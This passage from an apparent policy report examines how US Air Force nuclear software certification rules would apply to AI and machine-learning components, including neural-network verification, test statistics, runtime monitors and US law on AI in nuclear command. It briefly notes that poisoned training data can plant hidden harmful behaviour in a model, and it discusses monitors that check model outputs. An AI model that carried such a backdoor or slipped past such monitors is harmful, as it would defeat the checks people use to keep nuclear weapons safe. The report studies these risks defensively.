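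The exclusion for aircraft mission planning, in the note to paragraph 3.1.5.6.2, would cover a model that worked out target coordinates from satellite images, as long as an operator entered the coordinates. If a model aboard the aircraft wrote new coordinates directly into the weapon system, the reason for the exclusion would no longer apply. A component that moves targeting data within the aircraft already needs an NSATE under paragraph 5.1.1.1, and one that creates or changes the data would probably need an NSCCA, because the manual protects targeting data as a Critical Signal.

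| Use of the model | Paragraph | Review | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a Critical Signal | 5.1.2.1 | NSCCA | Moving the model off the signal's path |
| Validates a Critical Signal | 5.1.2.3 | NSCCA | Using the output only as a report to the crew |
| Image-based navigation in a guided weapon | 5.1.1.2 | NSATE, or exempt with a second independent source | Dependence on the other source |
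| Merges navigation sources | 5.1.1.2.2, 5.1.2.1 and 5.1.2.3 | Most likely NSCCA | Keeping the result out of navigation validation |
| Navigation used only to block release | 5.1.1.2.1 | Exempt from NSATE | Use in navigation validation |
| Intrusion detection with a guard | 5.1.1.4 | NSATE | Certification by an approved agency |
| Intrusion detection without a guard | 5.1.2.4 | NSCCA | Certification by an approved agency |
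| Tests safing parts and could pass a faulty one | 5.1.1.3.5 | NSATE | An update to test limits only |
| Maintenance analysis with one-way data | A2.5 | Not nuclear critical | Replacing a test of a critical part |
| Aircraft mission planning | 3.1.5.6.2 | Outside certification | Entering data without an operator |

### AI that writes or checks code

Under the manual, an AI system that helps a programmer write nuclear software is a tool, not part of the weapon system, and certification applies to what it produces. Paragraph 4.4.3.1 requires generated source code to meet the same requirements as any other source code and says it should be intelligible and easy to audit. A developer who used an AI system to write consent software would submit ordinary source code, normally in Ada, C or C++, and reviewers would examine it as if a person had written it.

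The drafters probably had older code generators in mind, which always turn the same diagram into the same code. An AI system may write a different program each time it receives the same request. The bit-for-bit comparison at the end of a review still works, because it starts from the saved source code, not the request. The volume of code is a more serious problem. If a developer can produce ten times as much code with AI and reviewers still have to read all of it, the review will take longer or become less careful.

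Paragraph 8.2.10 does not require certification of compilers and test software. Tools should be mature and come from a reputable source, and the Safety Center may disqualify a tool or vendor based on threat information. "Mature" is hard to apply to AI systems, which companies replace every few months. The manual defines maturity for real-time operating systems, with requirements that include five years on the market, but not for tools.

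Paragraph 8.2.11 sets a stricter rule for tools that translate source code into machine code. Developers must acquire these tools in ways that prevent anyone from planting malicious code, for instance through "blind buys," in which the seller does not know that the product is for a nuclear weapon system. An AI coding system translates English into source code, so the rule does not literally apply to it. This omission is tolerable as long as people can read the output, but the rule would cover an AI system that produced machine code directly. Such a system would also leave reviewers without source code to evaluate.

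Reviewers can also use AI, since an NSCCA or NSATE may include tool-based analysis. Their plan, which the Safety Center approves, must list every verification tool and summarize its use. Reviewers must develop or obtain their tools independently of the developer, but the manual does not require the tools to differ from the developer's. If the same AI system wrote and checked the code, it might overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Using a different system, or at least not relying on AI alone, would better serve the purpose of independence.

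This lenient treatment does not extend to a model inside equipment that tests weapon parts, which comes within the criteria under paragraph 2.2.4.

### How nuclear weapon programs use AI now

The best documented use is in design. In June 2026, NNSA announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that its laboratories developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing (NNSA, 2026). Scientists dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful tests in May. NNSA said the vehicle cost a fifteenth as much and took a seventh as long to develop as it would have with traditional manufacturing, but the announcement did not give the underlying figures.

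Williams (2026), who heads NNSA, explains in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that Aires Tide measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target but is not itself a weapon. The laboratories used a commercial AI model on classified computers with no outside connection, Williams writes. The White House's Genesis Mission, which links the national laboratories' supercomputers with AI, is also meant to improve warhead designs, find new materials and speed up production. Williams separates this work from decisions to use nuclear weapons, which belong to the president alone.

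In October 2025, a nominee for a senior NNSA post told a congressional committee in writing that the agency was using AI to maintain and modernize every current warhead, according to The Washington Times (2025). The nominee's examples were materials discovery, design optimization and advanced manufacturing. Maintaining a warhead here means keeping an aging design in service, and the statement does not imply that an AI model runs inside one.

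The Air Force criteria do not apply to AI that helps to make a warhead, because it does not handle a Critical Signal. The Department of Energy's digital assurance rules are more relevant, since they cover digital technology used to design, produce or test weapons.

The evidence on aircraft and missile maintenance is older. AIwire's *Air Force Looks to AI to Help Maintain Bombers, ICBMs* (2022) reported that Air Force Global Strike Command would use software from the company Virtualitics to make its bombers and Minuteman III missiles more reliable. Officials quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* also expect AI to help with maintenance and logistics, but this does not show that AI is already used for either.

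This evidence doesn't show whether AI has written nuclear critical code or whether a machine-learning component runs inside a US nuclear weapon system. Software companies now use AI coding tools so widely that some contractors may well use them on nuclear programs. An outside reader cannot check the Air Force's list of certified items.

The Air Force software manual requires little or no review for nearly all the documented uses of machine learning. Programs have started with design, production and maintenance, where a person can check the results before anyone relies on them. Designers have the least reason to want the models that would need an NSCCA, such as one that creates a command, because a switch already does this.

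### What tracing the signal leaves out

The manual traces each signal only from a person's action onward, so its classifications don't cover models that influence the decision to act. The clearest examples are models in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will appear there first. The risks it describes include automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

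A similar problem could occur in the cockpit if a model condensed a dozen weapon status reports into one sentence for the crew. The criteria cover such a model as monitoring software, but it is not nuclear critical if it cannot interpret or change a Critical Signal or stop a Safing Command. If its summary left out a warning, the crew might keep a weapon prearmed when they would otherwise have withdrawn consent. No signal would have malfunctioned, because the crew would not have sent any. The manual reduces this risk by requiring a dedicated display of the weapon's status and alerts that only a person can clear, but these protections would help only if the crew still looked at the original reports.

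Starting with the person's action makes sense because almost everything that crews and commanders read can affect their decisions, including weather forecasts and news reports, and the Air Force could not certify it all. But the classification therefore reflects a model's access to the weapon, not its influence on people. A route planner that a crew always follows may affect a mission more than a navigation model that needs an NSATE.

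### How MIL-STD-882 would grade the same cases

The US military's general safety standard can take advice into account. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, applies to all kinds of defense systems. A tutorial from NDIA, a defense industry association, quotes its rule that engineers must judge software by the severity of the possible harm and the degree of control that the software has over hardware. The combination determines how much analysis and testing the software needs. Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, sets out five categories of control, which in simplified form are:

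1. **Autonomous.** The software controls hardware, and nobody and nothing else can detect a problem and safely intervene.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** Independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, or the software displays information on which an operator must act immediately.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant.** Someone or something else must complete the command, or the software supplies information for critical decisions. In both cases there are several independent safeguards.
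4. **Influential.** The software supplies safety-related information for decisions, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. **No safety impact.** The software neither controls safety-significant hardware nor supplies or carries safety-significant information.

The top severity level, "catastrophic," begins with a single death or a loss of $10 million, so it covers both a fatal hoist accident and a nuclear detonation. Severity therefore does little to distinguish the nuclear cases, and their ranking depends mostly on control.

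Some results would match the Air Force's. Nobody can intervene after a bomb has left the aircraft, so software that merges the bomb's navigation sources would probably be autonomous, or semi-autonomous if an independent check could still stop the bomb from arming. This classification fits the NSCCA. An intrusion-detection model used without a guard would also be autonomous. If there is a guard, the standard makes a distinction that the Air Force manual does not. The model would be semi-autonomous if the guard depended on its alarms, and redundant if the guard had several other ways to notice an intruder.

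Other cases would rank differently under MIL-STD-882E than under the Air Force criteria. The speech model for prearm consent might be only in the redundant category, because a second crew member must also consent and other barriers separate the command from a detonation. The Air Force makes no such allowance for software that can start a Critical Signal. Mission planning, which the Air Force excludes from certification, could be redundant or influential because it supplies information for important decisions. A planning model and a consent model could therefore share a category, although the Air Force puts them at opposite extremes. Navigation that only blocks release, and image-based navigation with an independent second source, would also receive a grade instead of an exemption.

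The Air Force's approach is better suited to components that issue commands, because designers cannot cite other safeguards as a reason to inspect critical code less closely. MIL-STD-882E has a category for software that only informs people, so it is better suited to components that give advice. But it might not cover a warning system that misled the officials who order a strike. According to its foreword, the standard is meant to protect people from accidental death and injury, and a strike that officials deliberately order on bad information is not clearly an accident.

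The standard has no guidance of its own on AI or machine learning, as a speaker at an NDIA conference pointed out. A working group that includes the Pentagon's AI office has been considering whether to revise or replace it. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that the group's technical team had found 62 gaps in the text by October 2024, and that the Air Force would draft a new version if the group recommended one. The latest edition listed in a commercial catalogue of standards, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), predates that review.

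## Whether a trained model could meet the criteria

Suppose the designers of a guided missile want a small neural network to help with navigation validation, the check that the missile will reach its authorized target. A neural network is a machine-learning component that passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and, in the most common design, outputs zero if the sum is negative. The designers' network takes ten measurements from the missile's inertial unit and radar, has two layers of 50 neurons, and outputs one score, which counts as good navigation if it is above a set threshold. The network's 3,151 weights, including a constant for each neuron, stay fixed after training.

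Because the network validates a Critical Signal, it would need an NSCCA, the strictest independent review. The U.S. Air Force software manual has no separate rules for models, so reviewers would have to apply the rules for ordinary code. The network could meet most of the rules on how developers write and run a program, but it would have much more trouble with those that require developers to show what the program does.

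### Rules the network could meet

The program that evaluates the network takes perhaps 40 lines of C. It multiplies, adds and replaces negative sums with zero.

| Rule | Paragraph | How the network could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Use Ada, C or C++ and follow an industry coding standard | 9.2.2, 9.2.6 | Developers write the 40 lines in C |
| Use the same memory layout at every start, and compile nothing while running | 9.2.5 | The weights stay at fixed addresses |
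| Keep constants in read-only memory | 9.3.1.3 | The weights are constants |
| Allocate no memory after startup | 8.15.5 | The network never changes size |
| Use no global or uninitialized variables and no unlimited recursion | 8.15.2 to 8.15.4 | The program needs none of these |
| Execute in a predictable order, with nothing random | 8.16.2 | Every run does the same 3,050 multiplications in the same order |
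| Contain no unused code | 8.15.1 | One test can run every line |

The rule on predictable order applies only to software that cancels commands or issues Safing Commands, but this network would satisfy it anyway. The network is easier to certify than ordinary code in one respect, because every run takes the same number of steps and engineers can therefore calculate the longest possible running time without searching for the slowest input.

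Developers would have to write the evaluation program themselves. Many commercial machine-learning packages compile code while they run or divide the work among processor cores in an order that varies, and either practice could break the rules.

The last row of the table shows why compliance proves little. The manual's preferred test for unused code is statement coverage, in which testers record which lines run during a set of tests. For an ordinary validation program with 200 rules, such as rejecting the navigation if two altitude readings differ by more than 300 meters, testers would need inputs that trigger every rule, and they would learn a good deal about the program by finding them. But a single input runs all 40 lines of the network's code if at least one of the 100 neurons has a negative sum and at least one has a positive sum.

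A network with random weights would still have complete coverage and could pass every rule in the table, because the rules apply to the 40 lines and the behavior comes from the weights. Testers could instead record which neurons output zero, but 100 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations of zero and nonzero outputs. Many of these can never occur, but no test program could cover the rest.

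### Changing the weights in service

Some machine-learning systems keep adjusting their weights as new data arrive. Paragraph 8.4 of the manual forbids software from modifying "its own instructions or the instructions of any other application." Weights are data, so a network that adjusted them in flight would not literally break this rule.

Paragraph 8.3.3 more clearly excludes a network that adjusts its weights after it is fielded. It allows a program office to field only certified software configurations, and it suggests a bit-for-bit comparison to show that the fielded version matches the certified one. Because the weights count as software, the missile would be running an uncertified version after the first adjustment.

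Ordinary navigation software also changes its numbers in flight. For example, it may continually estimate how far a gyroscope has drifted and correct for the error, and nobody treats each new estimate as new software. Engineers wrote the equations for the drift, so reviewers can check how large the correction can become and what it affects. Adjusting all of a network's weights, by contrast, could change its behavior in almost any way. The manual doesn't specify when such in-flight changes count as new software, so a program office that wanted to adapt only a few numbers within fixed limits would need a ruling from the Air Force Safety Center.

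### Rules the network would struggle to meet

**Tracing requirements.** Paragraph 8.2.1.1 requires developers to trace nuclear surety requirements down to the lowest unit of the software, "typically the function or procedure." In an ordinary program, the requirement to reject conflicting positions would trace to a function that compares them. In the network, that requirement and every other one would trace to the same function, which evaluates all 3,151 weights. A developer could literally comply by recording this, but reviewers couldn't use the records to find missing or unwanted behavior.

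Civil aviation has the same difficulty. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that the behavior of systems trained on data may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts.

**Auditable source code.** Reviewers must be able to understand and audit source code easily. The 40 lines of C pass this test, but it is unclear whether the weights also count as source code. If they do, they fail, because a reviewer could read all 3,151 in under an hour, at one per second, and still not know what score the missile would receive in a steep dive.

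If the weights are not source code, the training data and training program are the closest thing to it. The bit-for-bit comparison at the end of an NSCCA would then require reviewers to repeat the training and obtain identical weights. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so the developers would have to record every random choice and the reviewers would need matching hardware and software. This is feasible for a small network. A match would prove that the weights came from the data, but not that the data were good.

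**Outside code.** Paragraph 8.2.9 bars open-source and commercial software unless its source code is available and the developer has reviewed it to the level that certification requires. The invented network can avoid this problem because its developers can write the program and train the weights from scratch. Developers of larger models often start with a network that somebody else has trained. Even if that network's weights are published, developers cannot review them in the manual's sense. Reading 100 million weights at one per second would take more than three years, and the reader would learn very little.

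**No unintended action.** An NSCCA must show that the system performs its authorized functions "and nothing else." A small network has an advantage over a large program here because its only output is one number, and if the designers protect the surrounding memory, it cannot send a message or alter another program. The main harm it can do is to give a passing score when it should not, so reviewers must show that no input produces a false pass.

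Reviewers can't check a trained model by reading its weights. An NSCCA also looks for sabotage, and researchers have shown that training data can give a model harmful behavior that ordinary tests do not reveal. A reviewer has a chance of noticing a planted instruction in ordinary source code, but a network has no separate line that contains the harmful behavior.

Paragraph 1.5 of the U.S. Air Force design manual requires the design of any weapon system to allow verification of all applicable criteria. A model that has never given a wrong answer could still fail this requirement if reviewers had no way to check that it meets the criteria. The program office could request a deviation, but it would then have to estimate the remaining risk, which requires evidence from proofs or tests.

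### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a property holds for every input in a range, including inputs nobody has tested. For neural networks, the usual method is to calculate bounds on each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron outputs 2x − y, where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output must be between 0.5 and 1.1. A verification tool repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has bounds on the final score. If the upper bound is below the passing threshold, no input in the range can pass.

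The bounds are often too wide to settle the question. If two neurons both depend on x, a simple calculation may assume that x is at its highest for one and at its lowest for the other, which is impossible. To tighten the bounds, the tool divides the input range into smaller pieces and calculates bounds for each, but the number of pieces can grow enormously.

The best public evidence on these tools comes from an annual competition. Each task gives a tool a network and a property, and the tool must prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Eleven teams entered, and the main track had 24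 sets of tasks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 sets a year earlier.

The 2026 networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The examples below show how much the properties varied:

| Networks | Weights in each | What the tools had to prove or disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), 45 networks | About 13,000 | Ten properties of the turn advice, over ranges of five inputs |
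| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold for every state in the permitted range |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts, from Collins Aerospace | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in an expected range |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of full brightness |
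| VGG-16, for recognizing images | 138 million | An image keeps its label when between one and all 150,528 of its values change slightly |

The invented navigation network is about as large as the networks for control systems, although it has ten inputs and they have two to six. A useful property to prove would be that the score never passes if the inertial and radar positions differ by more than 2 kilometers, whatever the other measurements are. Proving this for the whole input range is realistic for such a small network. A proof would be much stronger evidence than any number of successful tests and would meet much of the "nothing else" requirement.

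Proofs about image networks cover much less. A typical proof shows that tiny changes to the pixels of one picture won't change the label the network gives it. It doesn't show that the label is correct, and it doesn't apply to a picture of the same place under snow. Nobody has a mathematical definition of when a photograph matches a map, so engineers can't formally state the property they most want to prove.

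Limited proofs can also take a lot of computing time. One set of tasks used image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easier to verify. One of these classifiers labeled about 84 percent of the test images correctly, but the tool could confirm that the label stayed correct under every permitted change for only 66 percent of the images. Across six such classifiers, the tool failed to finish about one task in 20 within 1,000 seconds.

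Verification tools also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid example, and α,β-CROWN gave one. A false proof is usually discovered only when another tool finds a violation, so a mistake shared by all the tools could go unnoticed. One set of tasks therefore contains deliberately hidden violations. It would be safer if each tool produced a proof that a small, separate program could check, and the organizers hope to require this eventually. Until then, NSCCA reviewers could run two unrelated tools.

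Rounding also makes the missile's calculations differ from those in the proof. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas a processor rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues created a separate category for reported violations that satisfy the output conditions only within a margin of 0.0001. Missile designers could allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need, such as a score below 0.49 when the passing threshold is 0.5.

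Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, contributed to this research by helping to propose a set of tasks about power grids, in which networks with 4,000 to 680,000 weights predict how to run the grid. The tools check whether the worst violation of the grid's physical limits stays within a tolerance. The Air Force Research Laboratory also supported some of the work behind the competition. The same methods could apply to a weapon component, but the power-grid tasks don't show that anyone has used them that way.

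### How much testing would be needed

Testing can measure things that proofs can't, such as how often the network gives a false pass in realistic flights. If the network fails each trial independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials without a failure to bring this probability down to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when p is small.

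The table applies this formula to three of the Air Force's limits on failures in the weapon system:

| Limit | Event | Trials needed with no failures | Time at one trial per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10³ | False signal that navigation is good | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10⁶ | Inadvertent prearm command | About 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 10¹² | Inadvertent programmed launch | About 3 trillion | 95,000 years |

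Testers could check the navigation limit in a simulator. The other limits are harder to test than they appear in the table because they apply to a whole service life, so each trial has to represent one. A model that could cause a false prearm command and runs ten times a second would run 360 million times over an aircraft's life of 10,000 flight hours. To keep the chance of a false command below one in a million over that life, the model could fail only about three times in 10¹⁵ runs. Testers would need roughly 10¹⁵ runs without a failure to show this.

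For the navigation limit, testers would need about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 to reach the same confidence if they saw one failure. If the developers retrained the network to correct that failure, testers would have to start the count again, because the retrained network might fail somewhere else. With ordinary code, reviewers can sometimes show that a correction leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

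The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers take 3,000 test cases from 30 recorded flights, many of the cases will share the same weather, terrain and sensor faults. In the worst case they count as only 30 trials, enough to show a failure rate below about 10 percent, not 0.1 percent. The software manual requires NSCCA reviewers to use data that accurately represent operational use. Nuclear-armed missiles have never been used in war, so the data would have to come from test flights and simulations. The formula also assumes that failures happen by chance, so passing the tests would be weak evidence against sabotage.

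All of this applies to ordinary software too, but reviewers can combine those tests with an inspection of the program's logic. They have to rely more on the tests when they review a trained model.

Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 trials have a joint failure rate of one in a million only if they fail independently. Testing them separately would then take about 3,000 trials per barrier instead of 3 million trials. If a tenth of each barrier's failures have a shared cause, the joint rate is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the target. Two networks trained on the same pictures could easily share failures. For example, if none of the pictures showed snow, both networks might be unreliable in winter.

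Testing for independence doesn't save any work either. For the joint rate to be close to one in a million, the second barrier could fail in no more than about one of every 1,000 cases where the first fails. Testers would need to see about 3,000 failures of the first barrier, with the second working every time. At one failure per 1,000 trials, that takes about 3 million trials. Designers therefore have to base the case for independence on the design, for example by giving the second barrier a different sensor and no trained parts.

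### A simple monitor around the model

One such barrier is a monitor, a small ordinary program that blocks any model output that breaks a simple rule. The closest precedent in the software manual is the keep-alive device, but that device responds only when the main processor stops sending signals, while a monitor would have to detect wrong outputs.

This works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. An image-based navigation model might search thousands of positions on a map for the best match to a picture. Ordinary code can then compare the picture with the proposed part of the map and reject a poor match. The reviewers could focus on the comparison code, which they can read. In the invented missile, a monitor could reject the navigation if the inertial and radar positions were more than 2 kilometers apart, whatever the network's score. The safety property from the previous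 example would then hold without any proof about the network.

A monitor only catches errors that its rule describes. If the inertial unit and the radar were both wrong by the same amount, the distance check would pass. The share of errors a monitor catches is also hard to measure. Suppose the network gives a false pass once in 1,000 trials and the monitor is supposed to stop 99 percent of those false passes, leaving one in 100,000 trials. To show the 99 percent rate with 95 percent confidence, the monitor would have to stop 299 false passes in a row, which would take about 300,000 trials.

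Under the manual, a component does not get a lighter review merely because a monitor follows it. If the monitor's rule is sufficient by itself, a program office could plausibly argue that the monitor alone performs the navigation validation and that the network can only withhold approval. But the designers would then have less reason to include the network, which would mainly add a way for a valid weapon to fail. Monitors are therefore more useful for a model that supplies something ordinary code can't, such as a match between a picture and a map.

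### What aviation regulators ask for

European aviation regulators are trying to make up for the lack of readable logic with evidence about the data and the training. EASA wants applicants to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that it performs safely within them. For machine learning, this includes:

- how the developers selected, labeled and protected the data, and whether the data represent real operations;
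- whether the model performs well on cases outside its training data and tolerates small disturbances;
- how the developers control changes to the model;
- how the operator will detect falling performance or changes in the incoming data.

EASA does not accept a person "in the loop" as sufficient protection, and it holds that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. It is more flexible about tools, which may need no approval of their own if someone independently and fully checks their output. A tool whose output people rely on without such a check should meet a standard that matches the risk.

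Most of this framework is still guidance or a proposal. In March 2024, EASA published guidance for AI that assists people and for AI that acts under human oversight, and it released a draft of the next edition in June 2026. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects will maintain the current level of safety. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

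Training data never enter the weapon, and the Air Force's software manual has no rules for selecting, labeling or protecting them. The service could fill much of that gap by borrowing EASA's questions.

Other parts of the approach would transfer less well. EASA relies partly on monitoring in service, which suits airliners that fly every day. A nuclear missile's final navigation check has no comparable service record, and its first real use would be too late to discover a problem. Nobody can supervise the check after launch, so it resembles EASA's highest level of automation, which the 2024 guidance does not cover. EASA asks developers how they protect data against interference, but an NSCCA also requires reviewers to search for sabotage by the developers themselves.

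### Proving ordinary code instead

AI may also reduce the need for trained components by making ordinary code easier to verify. To prove a program correct, engineers write a precise statement of what it must do, then construct a mathematical proof that the code does this for every permitted input. A small checking program verifies each step of the proof. This work has traditionally taken specialists much longer than writing the code. An AI system can search for the proof, and reviewers don't have to trust the system because a faulty proof will fail the check. They still have to read the statement carefully, because the check doesn't show whether the requirement itself is right.

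The verification competition offers some indirect evidence that AI can do demanding work of this kind. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It solved 3,108 tasks in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organizers recorded no wrong answers from it. Vibecheck verifies neural networks, so its success doesn't directly show how well AI can prove flight software correct.

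Ordinary code with a proof would probably be a better choice than the invented navigation network. Engineers can specify how to compare ten measurements, and the program would meet the rules on tracing requirements and auditing source code, which are hard for the network to meet. Trained models have a clearer advantage with pictures and sound, where nobody can write such a specification, but verification tools can also prove the least in those cases.

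## What law and policy add about AI and nuclear weapons

The Air Force's engineering criteria cover the path of a command from a person's action to the weapon. Most political commitments about AI and nuclear weapons concern an earlier step, the decision to use a weapon. In between, the command system passes the president's order to the crews, who check that it is genuine. No public text on AI protects all of these steps with a binding rule.

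### What the government has committed to

The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a statement of nuclear strategy, contains the broadest commitment. The department published it on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers the crews and the passing of the order, while "informing" covers early warning and advice, which the Air Force criteria leave out.

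The promise to keep a human "in the loop" does not specify how much the person must do. Suppose a warning model falsely reports an attack once a year. If officers compare each report with independent sensors and reject 999 of every 1,000 false reports, one will get past them about every 1,000 years. If they come to trust the model and reject only nine in ten, one will get past them about every ten years. A human is in the loop in both cases. The promise is also only executive policy, which a president can change without asking Congress.

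Congress took up the subject in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the provision's title as "Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence to support strategic deterrence." The provision sets out a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the three safeguards it mentions:

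- "the functionality of weapons systems";
- "the validation of communications from command authorities";
- "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

Section 1638 also calls for particular care when the government adds machine-learning tools. Neither the 2024 surety instruction nor the Air Force software manual mentions these tools. Section 1638 is an enacted statement of national policy, but it assigns no office a task and sets no test or deadline, so a certifier could not measure whether an engineer had complied with it.

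Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop the provision. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes the provision as keeping final authorization under human control. The wording is a little narrower. It presupposes that the president makes the decision, and it protects the human actions that carry it out. It does not limit AI's role in the information the president receives.

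In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 mostly concerns what follows that decision, although Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats the statement and the statute as the same policy. The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and provides no means of inspection. Compliance would be hard to verify anyway, because an outside observer cannot see how much a leader relied on a model's advice.

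Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, governs autonomy in weapons and binds the department. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive's special review applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A missile that flies to coordinates chosen by people does not select its target, so this review would add little for most nuclear weapons.

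US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear order, has made a similar promise in speeches. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions. His speech does not bind his successors or give certifiers a standard to apply.

### What is in force in December 2026

No public document has replaced the 2022 posture review. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* (2026) reports that the Trump administration decided against a full interagency review and that the Pentagon has been reviewing nuclear strategy internally. The 2022 promise is therefore the latest public wording, but it is fairly weak evidence of the current administration's policy, because an internal review could change that policy without anyone outside learning of it.

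Section 1638 is enacted law. In its account of the Senate proposals in mid-2026, the Arms Control Association still treats the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 as current. It traces the idea of a statutory ban on AI launch decisions to a bipartisan group in Congress in 2023. It describes the ban as a new proposal, so the authorization act for fiscal year 2026 probably did not contain one.

The main proposal is section 1647 of *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. If enacted, it would bar the Secretary of Defense from using AI or autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The committee reported the bill in June 2026. LegiScan's record of the bill, *US SB4784* (2026), shows that a vote to begin debate on 14 July failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. *Important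 Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its own bill, but the Senate text was still the committee's.

### What the proposed bans would cover

The committee's ban would turn a promise about the decision into law, but several of its terms are imprecise. The bill defines "autonomy" to include any capability that makes a system's action automatic, but does not define "decision" in this clause. A fuze automatically determines the moment of detonation, so the ban makes sense only if "decision" means the choice to use the weapon.

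The bill's scope is also unclear. Its requirements cover only lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting, including AI that supports the decision to engage a target. A model used to recommend a nuclear strike might be covered, but one used only to report incoming missiles probably would not be. Because the ban applies to the Secretary of Defense, it would not bind the Department of Energy, which designs the warheads, or restrict the advice a president gets from elsewhere.

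Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would go further by barring the Department of Defense from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or for "the execution of launching or detonating" one. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee left the ban on nuclear targeting out of its own text.

"Execution" covers much more of the engineering than "decision." The Air Force allows software to send the final release signal once the crew have given the required commands. If a trained model calculated the best moment to release a bomb, the committee's ban would probably allow it, because people would already have made the decision, but Gillibrand's would probably forbid it. The neural network that checks a missile's navigation before arming is a harder case, because passing that check is one of the conditions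 for detonation.

| Step or function | Air Force criteria | Commitments already made | Proposed bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning and advice | Outside their scope | Posture review | Mostly not covered |
| Decision to use a weapon | Outside their scope | Posture review and Lima statement | Committee's bill |
| Choice of target | Protect the data once it is in the weapon system | No specific protection | Gillibrand's bill |
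| Passing and checking the order | Cover authorization equipment in the weapon system | Posture review and section 1638 | Possibly Gillibrand's bill |
| Authorization, prearming, launching and releasing | Require human intent and certified software | Posture review and section 1638 | Gillibrand's bill, for AI that executes a launch or detonation |
| Arming and navigation validation | Require certification but allow automatic action | Section 1638, in general terms | Possibly Gillibrand's bill |

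Law and policy overlap most with the Air Force rules on launching, where those rules already require a person to act. The gaps are in early warning, which is covered only by the promise in the posture review, and in targeting, which is covered even less. Today a model could propose a target, and an aircraft's operator could enter the target's coordinates, without breaking any of the published rules described here.

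Public law and policy are also weak on the network that carries orders from the president to the crews. Of these texts, only Section 1638 mentions AI in validating orders. The Air Force software criteria apply to equipment in the weapon system. The department's instruction on communications security for nuclear command is classified, so there may be strict rules that the public cannot see.

### Whether machine learning needs its own rule

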